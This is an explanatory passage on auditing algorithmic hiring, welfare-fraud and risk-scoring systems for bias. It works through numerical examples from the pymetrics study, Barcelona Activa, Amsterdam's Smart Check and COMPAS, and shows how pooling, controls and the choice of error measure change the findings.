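The other option is to estimate which group people belong to. In the United States, analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Census tables show the racial breakdown of people with a given surname, and census counts show where members of each group live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans but only one in every 10,000 white Americans. A person with that surname who lives there is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the probability that they are Black is 75%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Bommasani and colleagues did not attempt this estimate because they had no access to applicants' names.

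Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of 100 people have true selection rates of 50% and 40%, and the method assigns 80 people from each group correctly and 20 to the other group. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected, the people assigned to the first group include 40 selected members of that group and 8 from the other, for a rate of 48%. The rate for the second group is 42%. The measured gap is therefore six points instead of ten, and the impact ratio is 0.875 instead of 0.8.

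However, the mistakes may well be related to selection, because people's addresses reflect their income and schooling. Suppose the 20 people the method misassigns from the second group live in wealthier districts, and the system selects 12 of them but only 28 of the other 80. The 20 misassigned people from the first group live in poorer districts, and the system selects 6 of them but 44 of the other 80. The true rates are still 50% and 40%, but the estimated rates are 56% and 34%, so the estimated gap is more than twice the true one.

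An auditor can't tell from the estimates alone which of these has happened. The best check is to ask a sample of applicants for their race and compare their answers with the estimates, separately for selected and rejected applicants.

### Choosing what to control for

A gap that is too large to be luck may still come from a difference that the employer is entitled to consider. Suppose the job in the running example involves driving a forklift, and the system favours applicants who already have a licence:

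| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Without a licence | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Among people with a licence, men and women have the same selection rate, and the same is true among people without one. The whole ten-point gap arises because more of the men have licences. Analysts call this comparison *controlling* for a factor, here the licence.

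Now suppose the numbers stay the same, but the rows show whether applicants had a high rating from their last manager. If managers rated women lower than men who worked equally well, the ratings already reflect discrimination. With fair ratings, 75 of the women might have had a high one, and the system would have selected 50 women instead of 40. Controlling for the rating still makes the gap disappear. The auditor can't distinguish this case from the licence example using the table alone, and so has to find out how managers set the ratings. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this problem "included variable" bias.

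*Testing discrimination in practice* describes a similar dispute over pay. A study finds that a company pays women less per hour than men in equivalent positions, and the company replies that the gap disappears after controlling for college grades and performance reviews. But the company hasn't explained why women's reviews are worse. Comparing only "equivalent positions" is also a control, and it would hide any barrier that keeps women out of better-paid positions.

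With more than a few factors, the groups in such a table become too small to compare. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, and many employers have fewer applicants than that. Analysts then use *regression*, which estimates how much each factor contributes to the decision and what gap remains between the groups after accounting for these factors. It relies on strong assumptions, for instance that each extra year of experience adds the same amount to an applicant's chances.

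A large enough set of variables can reveal a person's race or sex even when no single variable does. An analyst who controls for all of them may find almost no gap, however badly the group fares. Opposing experts can each defend a different list of controls, and the textbook cites the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions as a case that turned into a dispute between their reports.

Analysts can avoid some of these disputes by controlling only for the predicted outcome, as Jung and colleagues did with the police stops. In hiring, that would mean comparing men and women with the same predicted job performance. A manager's rating would then matter only to the extent that it predicted performance. This works if the employer measures performance fairly, but not if the managers who gave the ratings also judge the performance.

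Auditors can first publish the gap without any controls, then show how it changes as they add each control and explain why they consider that control legitimate. If the gap drops from ten points to zero when they add managers' ratings, readers will know to ask how the managers decided those ratings.

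## Counting by job, by vendor, by stage and by person

The job that someone applied for is one more factor an auditor can control for, and that choice alone can decide whether a system passes. Imagine a vendor that screens applicants for warehouse jobs and finance jobs, with 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
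|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants for finance jobs have half the selection rate of white applicants, and a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. For warehouse jobs, white applicants have the lower selection rate. An audit that pooled the two jobs would find no gap because the gaps cancel out, but a Black applicant rejected for a finance job gains nothing when other Black applicants get warehouse jobs.

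Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. If finance is harder to get into and Black applicants are more likely than others to apply for it, their pooled selection rate will be lower even though the groups have the same selection rate within each job.

### Position by position at pymetrics

Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis of their own that pooled applications across employers and positions, and it showed no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all 4.2 million applications in their records, which run from December 2018 to December 2022. Black applicants' selection rate was 0.90 times that of white applicants, and no group's ratio fell below 0.8. Then they counted each position separately:

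| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These figures are corrected for testing many positions at once. The percentages are of the positions tested, not of all 1,746, because the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

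A tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because some positions attract far more people than others. The significance test adds to this effect because it detects a gap more easily where there are more applicants. Some positions with fewer applicants may have gaps just as wide that the test could not confirm.

The 26% and 15% are shares of the applications submitted by Black and Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary to which the researchers contributed, incorrectly gives them as shares of applicants. 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

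Small group sizes probably don't explain the 82 positions. The study compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, which tends to exaggerate gaps when groups are small. But there were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, and the researchers tested nearly as many positions for them. If small numbers explained the result, a similar number of positions should have shown adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, and only six did.

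Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, interviewed the researchers about why the pooled figures had looked clean. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published results partly fit that account, but they suggest that pooling mainly diluted wide gaps at some positions with narrow ones at others. If gaps in opposite directions had been cancelling out on a large scale, many positions should have shown adverse impact on white applicants, but only four did. Black applicants also had a lower average impact ratio than white applicants in every occupational group the study lists.

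Even partial pooling hid adverse impact. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs had an average impact ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six of those positions showed adverse impact on them. Only architecture and engineering jobs fell below the threshold, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures are based on ten positions or fewer.

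Dividing applicants by both race and gender also changes the result. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their own group, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of that increase may be due to chance, since the comparison now involves more groups, and they are smaller.

The larger weakness is that most applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount the harm, because the calculation left out some affected people and positions. The totals are probably too low, but it is less clear that the percentages are, because the employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that did not.

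The study also applies a US standard to a worldwide set of applicants. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country, so the results can't show how many positions broke US law. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

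Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the federal guidelines, which compared groups within each job. The EEOC has since rescinded those guidelines, but the case for counting by job doesn't depend on them. People apply for particular jobs, and a vendor's average combines the results of separate competitions.

### Counting across a vendor's clients

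Counting only by job has its own drawback, because many jobs have too few applicants to test. Suppose 50 employers use the same vendor, and each has 20 white and 20 Black applicants. Each selects ten of the white applicants and eight of the Black ones. At any single employer, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time, so 50 separate audits would find no statistically significant gap.

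An auditor can combine the evidence without mixing the jobs together:

1. For each job, work out how many Black applicants the system would have selected at that job's overall rate. Here the overall rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%, which gives nine of the 20.
2. Subtract that number from the actual one. Each employer selected eight, a shortfall of one.
3. Add up the results across all the jobs and compare the total with what luck would produce. The total shortfall is 50, whereas luck would typically produce a surplus or shortfall of about 11.

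Luck would produce a total that far from zero about once in 100,000 tries. Statisticians call this method the *Mantel–Haenszel test*. It compares people only with others who applied for the same job, so the result isn't distorted when groups apply for different jobs. But gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out. In the warehouse and finance example, a surplus of 15 would cancel a shortfall of 15, so the auditor needs the job-by-job results as well.

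Vendors don't always want decisions pooled. Workday, which sells hiring software, is asking a US court to stop applicants from suing it as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues, in part, that recruiters at each employer make the decisions and that its own role can only be judged job by job.

### Counting by person

*Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that a job applicant says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. None of the counts so far could test a claim like that, because they don't follow one person from employer to employer.

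Consider two employers that each reject 40% of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that both reject a given person is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they use the same model on the same information, anyone whom the first rejects will also fail at the second:

| | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 360 | 480 | 160 |
| One shared model | 600 | 0 | 400 |

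The selection rate is 60% in both cases, for each employer and for the vendor. The difference appears only when someone links the decisions about each person.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The pymetrics records contain a few cases as clear as the shared model in the table. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies with the same model. Usually the models were different, but they scored the same performance, often in similar ways. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days.

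Some people will be turned down everywhere through bad luck, so the researchers needed to know how often that would happen without any link between the decisions. Their *independence baseline* replaces each applicant with several random ones. If a woman applied to three positions, it asks how often three randomly chosen people, one at each position, would all be rejected. With rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%, the answer is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. For people who applied to *k* positions, the expected rate of systemic rejection is the average, over those people, of:

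(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the selection rate at the first position, s₂ the rate at the second, and so on.

Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline however many positions people applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. The average rejection rate across positions was 41.8%. If every position had had that rate and decisions had been independent, about 3% of the people with four applications and one in 6,000 of those with ten would have received no recommendation.

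The result for ten applications has drawn the most attention, but it is based on few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to around 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 were rejected from all four positions. Both results count positions, and the average employer in the data had 11 positions, so some of these people may have applied repeatedly to one firm.

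"Rejection" here also means that pymetrics did not recommend the applicant. Employers made the final decisions, which the researchers couldn't see. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as equivalent to a rejection by the employer because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. That is plausible for the busiest positions, but they cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

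To simulate whether the people who were shut out would have succeeded if they had applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of 1,000 random applicants through 495 models. This worked for 939 applicants, each of whom got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they listed the models that had judged that person, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. The lists averaged 145 models per person, up from 1.23, and the researchers drew random sets of applications from each one. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have brought the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, but with the real models it took 25. A recommendation only puts a person's application in front of a recruiter.

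These figures measure who gets past the screening, not how many people end up without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which people are left out without changing the total.

### Could the people rejected everywhere be unsuitable?

An applicant may also fail everywhere because she is a poor candidate for the jobs she chooses. The independence baseline doesn't account for this, because it replaces her with random applicants who may be much stronger.

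Differences between applicants can produce rates of universal rejection close to those Bommasani and colleagues found, even without monoculture. Suppose employers share no software and decide independently. One applicant in eight is weak, and each employer rejects weak applicants 90% of the time and everyone else a third of the time. The overall rejection rate is then 40%, close to the rate at pymetrics. About 9% of people with four applications would be rejected by all four employers, and about 4% of people with ten applications would be rejected by all ten.

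The researchers' main evidence against this explanation comes from a study in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, against a baseline of 33.3%. Among those with ten, 3.2% heard back from nobody, against a baseline of 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

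Two features of the data weaken this comparison. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing to each employer, so there were few weak candidates for everyone to reject. Employers deciding independently would match the baseline on these applications but exceed it on real ones. Kline and colleagues also seldom sent an identical application twice, so to count by person, Bommasani and colleagues had to treat applications as coming from the same individual if they matched on details such as name, race, sex and club memberships, even when the home addresses differed.

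The obvious fix is a baseline that allows some applicants to be stronger than others, but it creates a different problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used the results of 72 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to examine whether the models give the same wrong answers more often than independent models would. With a baseline that allowed only for each model's overall ability, the models appeared to agree far more often than expected. Once the baseline also allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected. In hiring, an applicant's unsuitability corresponds to a question's difficulty.

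A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows how allowing for hard cases can hide a real monoculture. They trained 57 models, 40 of them by the same method, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they analysed those 40 alone, they found almost no excess agreement, because any case that all 40 got wrong looked like a hard case. The excess appeared when they added models of other kinds, which got some of those cases right. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement, and advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance and report results under several.

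An auditor who estimated applicants' suitability from pymetrics scores would make this mistake, because anyone most of the models rejected would count as unsuitable, whether or not the models were right. The estimate has to come from outside the vendor, for instance from another firm's assessment or from job performance.

Bommasani and colleagues had no such measure, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about systemic rejection. Their simulation rules out the extreme version of the objection, in which some people are unfit for every job, at least as the models judge fitness. The milder version in the calculation above remains possible, because the least successful person in the sample got recommendations from 11% of the models, about the same success rate as the weak candidates in that example.

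Some of the excess must come from the shared system, since two employers using the same model will always agree about the same game results. We don't know how much of the rest reflects real differences between applicants. Employers could find out by letting a random subset of applicants through the first screening and seeing how they fare, as Bana's advice in Smith's interview suggests. If applicants whom every model would have rejected did as well as the others, unsuitability could not explain their rejections.

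The objection is weaker against the racial gaps. A regulator can open an inquiry into adverse impact without first showing that the rejected applicants were qualified, though their qualifications may matter later in judging whether the gap was justified.

### Counting by stage

A single application may also pass through several decisions, and a gap can build up across them. If women pass each of three stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio over the whole process is 0.73. The final figures can also look equal when women reach the shortlist at 0.75 times the men's rate but then do better than men at interview.

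*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) counts by stage at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an audit firm, and her paper recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously with support from outside evaluators, which is work such firms do.

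When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters. The analyst then searches a database of candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, reviews the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

Comparing only the two ends of this process, Galdón-Clavell found little difference between women and men. Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93 and is not a statistically significant difference. At the shortlisting stage, larger gaps appeared for some kinds of job:

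| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women's share of candidates fell between matching and shortlisting mainly in better-paid and full-time work. The drop was sharpest in real estate and architecture, where women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that they were shortlisted at less than half the men's rate. Of the 20 sectors Galdón-Clavell examined, women's share fell significantly in four, rose in healthcare and showed no significant change in the other 15.

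Some differences arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, against €17,639 for men, and the average for women was also lower in 15 of the 20 sectors. A selection rate can't show this gap because it measures only what happens after people enter the competition for a given job.

Counting the people in a dataset can't show who is missing from it. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but the audit found none in the agency's data. Their absence could be detected only by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. The platform let analysts filter by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of when they did so. Galdón-Clavell adds that someone may instead have removed older people while cleaning the dataset.

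The evidence for equality at the end of the process is weaker than the evidence for gaps in the middle. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends out a shortlist, so its hiring data may be incomplete. The salary comparison also seems to leave out many entries. Men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% across the whole dataset, higher than in any of the three salary bands. That could happen only if men were shortlisted at a higher rate in vacancies that the bands don't cover. The data also count pairings, so one person can appear many times, which makes the gaps look more certain than they are.

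A few of the audit's other figures are too unreliable to draw conclusions from. It reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but gives the size of that group as 242, and even one person would be 0.4% of 242. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, or about ten of 285 entries. Galdón-Clavell presents both sets of results as indicative.

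Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate halved in the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have roughly halved the gap. The rest of the decline might reflect fairer treatment or a change in who applied. The salary and contract figures pool all five years, so they don't show whether those gaps still existed by 2022.

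The stage count shows that much of the women's disadvantage arose at shortlisting, but it doesn't show who or what caused it. The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the men may have been better qualified for some of the jobs. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks people, and the agency didn't record the analysts' search terms or the candidates the platform left out. To separate the platform's effect from the analysts', the agency would have to save each search, the full list of profiles returned and the names the analyst chose.

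## Comparing the mistakes a system makes about each group

Selection rates show what share of each group gets through a process, but not whether the decisions were right. An auditor can check that when someone later learns the truth about each case, such as whether a borrower repaid or a welfare application contained an error.

Amsterdam's welfare model is a good case for learning the measures, because the journalists who got the city to test it published results for separate groups. The city built the model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

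A *confusion matrix* sorts a system's decisions into four kinds, according to what the system decided and what turned out to be true. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentages for the first version of the model. For 10,000 applicants in each group, they work out as follows:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deserved investigation | 3,536 | 2,088 |
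| Flagged, but did not deserve it | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Not flagged, but deserved it | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Not flagged, and did not deserve it | 2,261 | 3,928 |

Auditors can divide these counts in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not deserve investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
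| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of true cases caught | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone who deserved investigation | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Base rate | Everyone who deserved investigation ÷ everyone | 59.7% | 47.0% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The model therefore looks biased against non-Dutch people on the false positive rate and against Dutch people on the false discovery rate, and both calculations are correct.

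The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

These figures describe the model before the city adjusted it, but Lighthouse Reports doesn't say which of the city's three datasets they come from. The high base rates suggest the training and testing data, in which more than half the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. But the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, close to the 30% gap the city found when it tried the model on recent applications. Whichever dataset they come from, 60% and 47% are not reliable estimates of how many of Amsterdam's applicants deserve investigation.

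### The dispute over COMPAS

The same conflict between measures had caused a public argument in the United States in 2016. COMPAS, a Northpointe product, scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and some judges consulted the scores when deciding bail and sentences. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they later did.

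ProPublica found that COMPAS was right about Black and white defendants equally often but made different mistakes about each group. MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017) quotes its finding that Black defendants were "almost twice as likely" as white defendants to be labelled higher risk without reoffending. White defendants were more likely to be labelled low risk and then commit another crime.

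Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who got one went on to reoffend, which means the false discovery rates were similar. Three criminal-justice researchers also defended the tool, using *calibration*, a test of whether people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their race. Calibration matters to a judge because if a score of 8 meant a 70% risk for one race and 50% for the other, the judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

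Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. Her results imply false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants when any score above 4 counts as high risk. Critics had called that cutoff too low, but a large gap remained at a cutoff of 7. Longer criminal records did not account for the gap either. It persisted among people with few earlier offences, and it shrank but stayed large after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

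She also worked out how the gap could affect sentences if high-risk defendants got the maximum and everyone else got the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of possible sentences. With a range from zero to 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average, even with equal false discovery rates.

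### Why both sides could be right

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, as far as the records show. Differences in base rates like this can produce unequal error rates even when a score means exactly the same thing for everyone. Suppose a tool has only two ratings. In both groups, 60% of the people it rates high risk reoffend, and so do 30% of those it rates low risk:

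| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 700, of whom 420 reoffend | 300, of whom 180 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 300, of whom 90 reoffend | 700, of whom 210 reoffend |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |

More people in Group A have a high rating, so more people in the group have a high rating but don't reoffend. The false positive rate is that number divided by the group's total number of non-reoffenders, which is smaller in Group A. Both differences raise the group's false positive rate.

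Chouldechova derived the general relationship. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate, FDR for its false discovery rate and TPR for the share of true cases caught. Out of everyone in the group, the share wrongly flagged is FPR × (1 − p), and the share rightly flagged is TPR × p. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of wrong flags for each right one, which is also FDR/(1 − FDR). Rearranging gives:

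FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The main exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They asked for three things at once: calibration in each group, the same average score for people in both groups who have the predicted trait, and the same average score for people in both groups who lack it. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

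(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to scores from a panel of human experts.

Chouldechova's formula also helps to explain the Amsterdam figures:

| | p/(1 − p) | FDR/(1 − FDR) | TPR | FPR (product of the three) |
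|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 |

The products match the published false positive rates because the formula holds for any confusion matrix. The non-Dutch rate is 1.70 times the Dutch rate. The difference in the first column alone would make it 1.67 times as high, and the differences in the other two columns almost cancel out. So nearly all of the gap corresponds to the difference in base rates. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because the base rates come from officials' judgements about who deserved investigation, which may be biased.

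### What the proofs leave possible

These proofs rule out full equality on all the measures when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They don't show that reducing one kind of unfairness must make another worse, because a model can start out with larger gaps than it needs to have. People often read the results that way, however. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole and states that less bias on one definition will always mean more on another.

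Suppose that Amsterdam had found better information about Dutch applicants. Out of 10,000, the model now correctly flags 2,600 instead of 2,088, and wrongly flags 1,400 instead of 1,370. If nothing changes for non-Dutch applicants, every gap narrows:

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 13.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 17.5 |
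| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Share of true cases caught | 14.8 | 3.9 |

The gap in false positive rates is still wide, and the city cannot close all five gaps while the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. But it could have made this improvement without trading one kind of fairness for another.

Requiring exact equality can also have much worse results than accepting a small difference. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended if its false positive rate for Black defendants had to match its rate for white defendants while the false discovery rates stayed exactly equal. Allowing the false discovery rates to differ by even five points made a wide range of other combinations of error rates possible. But there is a limit to what small differences allow, since Kleinberg and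 colleagues also proved that a tool can come very close to meeting their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Amsterdam's repair and its pilot

Amsterdam trained the first model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

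The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To fix the model, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose there are 100 records for each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second have the label "investigation-worthy". The standard version of the method counts each of the 60 as 50/60 of a record and each of the 40 as 50/40, so that they add up to 50 in each group. It weights the remaining records so that they also add up to 50 in each group. The model then learns from data in which half of each group appears to be investigation-worthy. Amsterdam gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western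 one, and did the reverse for applicants without the label.

After reweighting, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had almost the same false positive share, but the gap between their false discovery rates grew substantially, so the trade-off between measures did appear here. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, but the journalists did.

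The gap between groups can also narrow because the system makes more mistakes about one of them. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a medical model for a population in which a minority group had a condition more often than the majority, at 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting made the shares of missed cases more equal, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority group, about 82 extra per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone checking only that figure would have overlooked the harm.

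In a fraud check, a missed case spares someone an investigation, so the harm would come from wrongly flagging people instead. A city could narrow the gap between groups by wrongly flagging more people from the group that had fared better. Auditors therefore need each group's error rates before and after a fix, not just the difference between them.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the gaps reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

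The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance, but they need not conflict on bias. If 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women had been wrongly flagged, the rate for women would have been 22% higher, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. A pilot of this size could therefore show a worrying pattern without establishing whether it would last.

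Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a cutoff that was too low for the real population. The model had learned from data in which most people deserved investigation. If only 7% of non-Dutch applicants had deserved it, 91% of the first model's flags on them would have been wrong instead of 33%, assuming its false positive rate and the share of true cases it caught stayed the same. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed gaps harder to explain. The gaps may have reversed because the pilot's applicants differed from the people in the training data. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that the two populations almost never match, although this is the usual assumption.

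In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about another year of testing. The work went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision, and the city had found in its own analysis that the caseworkers' decisions were biased too.

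### When nobody checks the people who were not flagged

An auditor can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share by investigating only the people a system flags. To calculate the false positive rate and the share of true cases caught, the auditor also needs to know the truth about the people it didn't flag, which organisations seldom know. Under Smart Check, staff with investigative powers examined the flagged applications. The rest went to ordinary benefits staff, who could refer them for investigation but didn't have to, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

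Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 applicants, and investigators find that 120 of them deserved to be flagged and 80 did not. If the auditor assumes that none of the other 800 deserved to be flagged, the system appears to have caught every true case, and its false positive rate is 80 out of 880, or 9%. If 200 of those 800 actually deserved to be flagged, the system caught only 120 of 320 true cases, or 38%, and its false positive rate is 80 out of 680, or 12%.

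The problem is worse when staff check one group's unflagged applications more often than another's. They will find more missed cases in the group they check more, so the system will seem more lenient towards that group even if it treats both the same.

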